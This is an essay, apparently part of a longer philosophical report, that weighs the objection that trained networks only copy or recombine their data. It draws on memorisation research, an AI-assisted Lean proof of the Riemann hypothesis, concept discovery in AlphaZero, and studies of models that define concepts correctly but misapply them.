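Anyone who argues about how a network acquired its concepts assumes that it has some. A common objection is that it has none, because a trained system only reproduces patterns in its data. This can mean that the system repeats stored text, that it rearranges pieces of stored text without reaching anything new, or that its output is not subject to any norm, however apt or original it may be. A weathercock, for example, usually points the right way, but it isn't trying to, so it makes no mistake if it rusts in place.

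The best-known version of the objection comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Most of the paper is about the practical risks of building ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in training text too vast for anyone to check. But it also describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to go together and not on what they mean. The stitching is a form of recombination, while the claim that meaning plays no part is closer to the complaint about norms. The word "parrots" also suggests copying. The paper appeared when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and people have since applied the phrase "stochastic parrots" to much more capable systems.

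### Stored text

Language models sometimes copy their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They found that 604 of these came word for word from the training data, including one that gave a person's name, address and phone number.

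But copying can't explain everything that models get right. Lucie-7B could add nearly all new pairs of numbers of up to 30 digits, and there are more such pairs than atoms in the Earth. A proof of a famous open problem is an even clearer case, because there is no finished proof for a model to copy.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the function

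ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum has a finite value if s is greater than 1. At s = 2, it is about 1.645. Riemann worked with an extended version of the function that also applies to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, carry information about how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. Some of the zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that a is exactly ½ at all the remaining zeros.

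Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros. But, as with the pupil's series, a finite list does not rule out a later exception. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that a proof has to cover all the relevant zeros, not just examples.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it ran to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had run it through several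 independent checking programs, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Claude had no finished proof to copy. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on one without AI for almost 12 years and had shown his work to a few others. But his draft was incomplete, and Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that it takes a completely different approach from Claude's. Claude's proof also didn't seem better than it was because of a generous reader, as the octopus's replies did because of the islander, since a checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible it looks.

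Lean can check that a proof establishes a certain line of code, but not that the line expresses what Riemann meant. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, made this point before the proof had been certified. The communities dealt with it by using a statement of the hypothesis that was already in the library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved this statement. So the proof counts as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because of how mathematicians use the words in the hypothesis, as one would expect from the teaching-practice claim.

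### Old ingredients and new ideas

A critic could accept all this and still say that Claude only combined ideas from its training data. That criticism would have some merit for an earlier result, an OpenAI model's proof in October 2026 of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that this proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis had "completely different ingredients". Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of that proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

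Mathematicians have since begun to work out how the argument goes. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained its core in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves, which number theorists study for other reasons. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. Mathematicians have combined divisibility and size limits in this way since the nineteenth century, for instance to prove that π is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, but nobody had used the method to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

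Whether that makes the proof new depends on what the critic means by "new". Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that proving the hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. On this view, a new connection is enough, even if every part of it is old. People also usually find new things by recombining old ones, as a composer does when writing a new tune with the same 88 piano keys as everyone else.

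Claude's share of the credit is harder to judge. In a note quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. He says Claude then went far ahead of him, and he credits it with suggesting how long to make a certain chain of constructions in the argument. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is therefore not evidence of what Claude would have done alone, but Alpöge's account makes it unlikely that all the new ideas were his. Three months earlier, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros are where Riemann thought they were.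 The best earlier result was 41.6%.

A critic can still claim that trained systems find new results but not new concepts. Mathematicians care about this difference. For example, someone who has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on can't subtract three from two, however skilled they are with those numbers, until someone introduces negative numbers. Nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof contains a new concept of this kind. Better evidence comes from a much older system that never learned from human work.

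### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that people didn't already have.

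The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal states along lines of play it preferred with those along lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction, a way of weighting the numbers in those states, that separated the two. They called such a direction a concept, which is a narrower use of the word than this report's, since AlphaZero can't say anything about chess or draw conclusions in words.

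Most directions found in this way would be uninteresting, so the researchers applied two tests. The first was whether a concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in other positions. The second was whether the concept was new. They checked whether internal states from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than states from human games did.

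Finally, the researchers taught some of these concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each player tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's moves for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved more than others. Four players are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain. A move counted as right if AlphaZero would make it, so the scores measure how well the players learned to choose as AlphaZero does. That is still a reasonable aim, since AlphaZero plays better than they do.

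This lesson reverses the roles in *Philosophical Investigations* §185. The grandmasters were the pupils. They had a finite number of examples and no stated rule, and they had to go on to new cases in the same way as a machine. That they could do this at all suggests that AlphaZero's way of grouping positions was not arbitrary and did not merely happen to fit its own games.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that concepts must come from initiation, because no one had initiated AlphaZero into anything. Meredith Williams could reply that it had only useful internal states, which weren't concepts until the grandmasters took them up. The claim about agreement also needs to be stated more carefully. Before the study, perhaps no two people sorted positions as AlphaZero did, yet it was still possible to get such a position right or wrong. The rules about how the pieces move and what counts as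 checkmate settled which it was, so people's agreement about those rules was enough, even without agreement about the concept.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Systems that produce new results still fail in ways that a person with the same abilities would not. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. The name refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

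"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" includes an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to supply a missing word in a poem with this scheme, GPT-4o chose one that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly, on a scale from 0 (no failures) to 1 (no better than chance). The average was 0.55 for recognising examples of the concept, and 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them. Guessing whether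 something is an example would be right half the time, so 0.55 means the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain that a few well-chosen exam questions can show that a person has understood a concept, because people misunderstand it in only a limited number of ways and the questions can be chosen to expose each one. A student who can define an ABAB scheme, for example, can almost always recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that they understand, as the teacher in Wittgenstein's example found with her pupil.

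These models may still have had some grasp of the concepts. People also fail to recognise things they can define, as when someone who can explain the sunk cost fallacy sits through a dreadful film because the ticket was expensive. The models in the study are now old, too. More recently, in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when the researchers counted a question as right only if the model was consistently right over repeated tries and close variants of the question.

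That drop could come from occasional slips. A model that errs at random on 3% of its tries will get a question right five times in a row about 86% of the time. But the mistakes were not spread evenly. Misreading pictures caused 73% of them, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This seems more like a problem with perception than a general failure to understand, since a person who misreads a blurred road sign may still know what a speed limit is. Even so, the results of both studies are a good reason not to infer from a brilliant proof that a model firmly grasps everything simpler.

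### Answering to a norm

Novel output doesn't show that a system answers to a norm. A program could write out every possible string of Lean code, shortest first, and stop when a checker accepts one as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof exists, the program would eventually stop, and its proof would be both correct and new. But the program would have no grasp of mathematics. The standard would lie entirely in the checker and in the people who decided what it should accept, as it does when a checker supplies the rewards in training.

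Claude can't have worked like that. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, later cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. With 40 characters to a line and 100 characters to choose from, there are about 10 to the power of 6 million strings of that length. To find a proof in any reasonable time, Claude must have been sensitive to which steps were promising and which followed from which. The weathercock has no such sensitivity. But a critic can still say that training made Claude's steps fit the norms of proof, as evolution made birds' wings fit the laws of flight, and that fitting a norm is not the same as trying to meet it.

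In *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further and says the AI proof is not mathematics. She compares it to reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter. The comparison is apt because whether someone has climbed a mountain depends on how they reached the top, just as whether a mark is a scar depends on whether a wound caused it. Someone who arrives by helicopter hasn't climbed Everest, but she is on the summit and can see as far as anyone who climbed it. If doing mathematics is like climbing, Cheng may be right about the proof, but having the concept of a prime number could still be like being on the summit, which doesn't depend on how someone got there.

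A defender of the view that training is part of having a concept should give up the charges of copying and mere recombination, at least for the strongest systems. Those charges are false claims about what networks can produce, and her view never depended on them, because it was about what makes a use of a word correct, not how many new uses a speaker can come up with. She should rest her case on answerability, and she can find some support for it in how people reacted to the proof. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, was criticizing Alpöge, not Claude, when he called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand.

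The defender has now set a standard that no amount of performance could meet, but that alone doesn't show that the standard has stopped describing concepts. No amount of driving skill gives someone a licence, yet licences exist and it matters who has one. If the defender means that a network lacks something like a licence, because nobody holds it responsible, she may well be right. But a skilled driver can drive even without a licence, and having a concept, in the sense of being able to classify, infer and speak correctly in new cases, seems much more like being able to drive.

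She can add that whether someone performs "correctly" depends on more than the performance itself. Driving on the left is correct in Britain because of what other people do and the rules they share, not because of the driver's skill. The teaching-practice and agreement claims likewise concern where the standard comes from, and they don't rule out a machine meeting it. Davidson and Millikan also require a past of the right kind, but a trained network might have one. The reply works only against someone who would exclude a network whatever it did, whatever its past and whatever practice its words belonged to. That person would need to explain what she still means by "concept".

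She would do better to say in advance what she would accept. Unprompted self-correction is a good candidate, such as a model going back over a sum and finding a forgotten carry. Masullo held his own work to a standard in this way. When other mathematicians released his draft, Conrad called it credible and said it had no major gaps, but Masullo said it was in no state "fit for submission or dissemination". GPT-4o, by contrast, chose a word that didn't rhyme and noticed only when someone asked. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples of a concept and later judge whether those examples were correct. The models' inconsistency ranged from almost 0 to 0.64, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance. How well models hold their output to a standard they can state therefore varies widely, and researchers can measure it.
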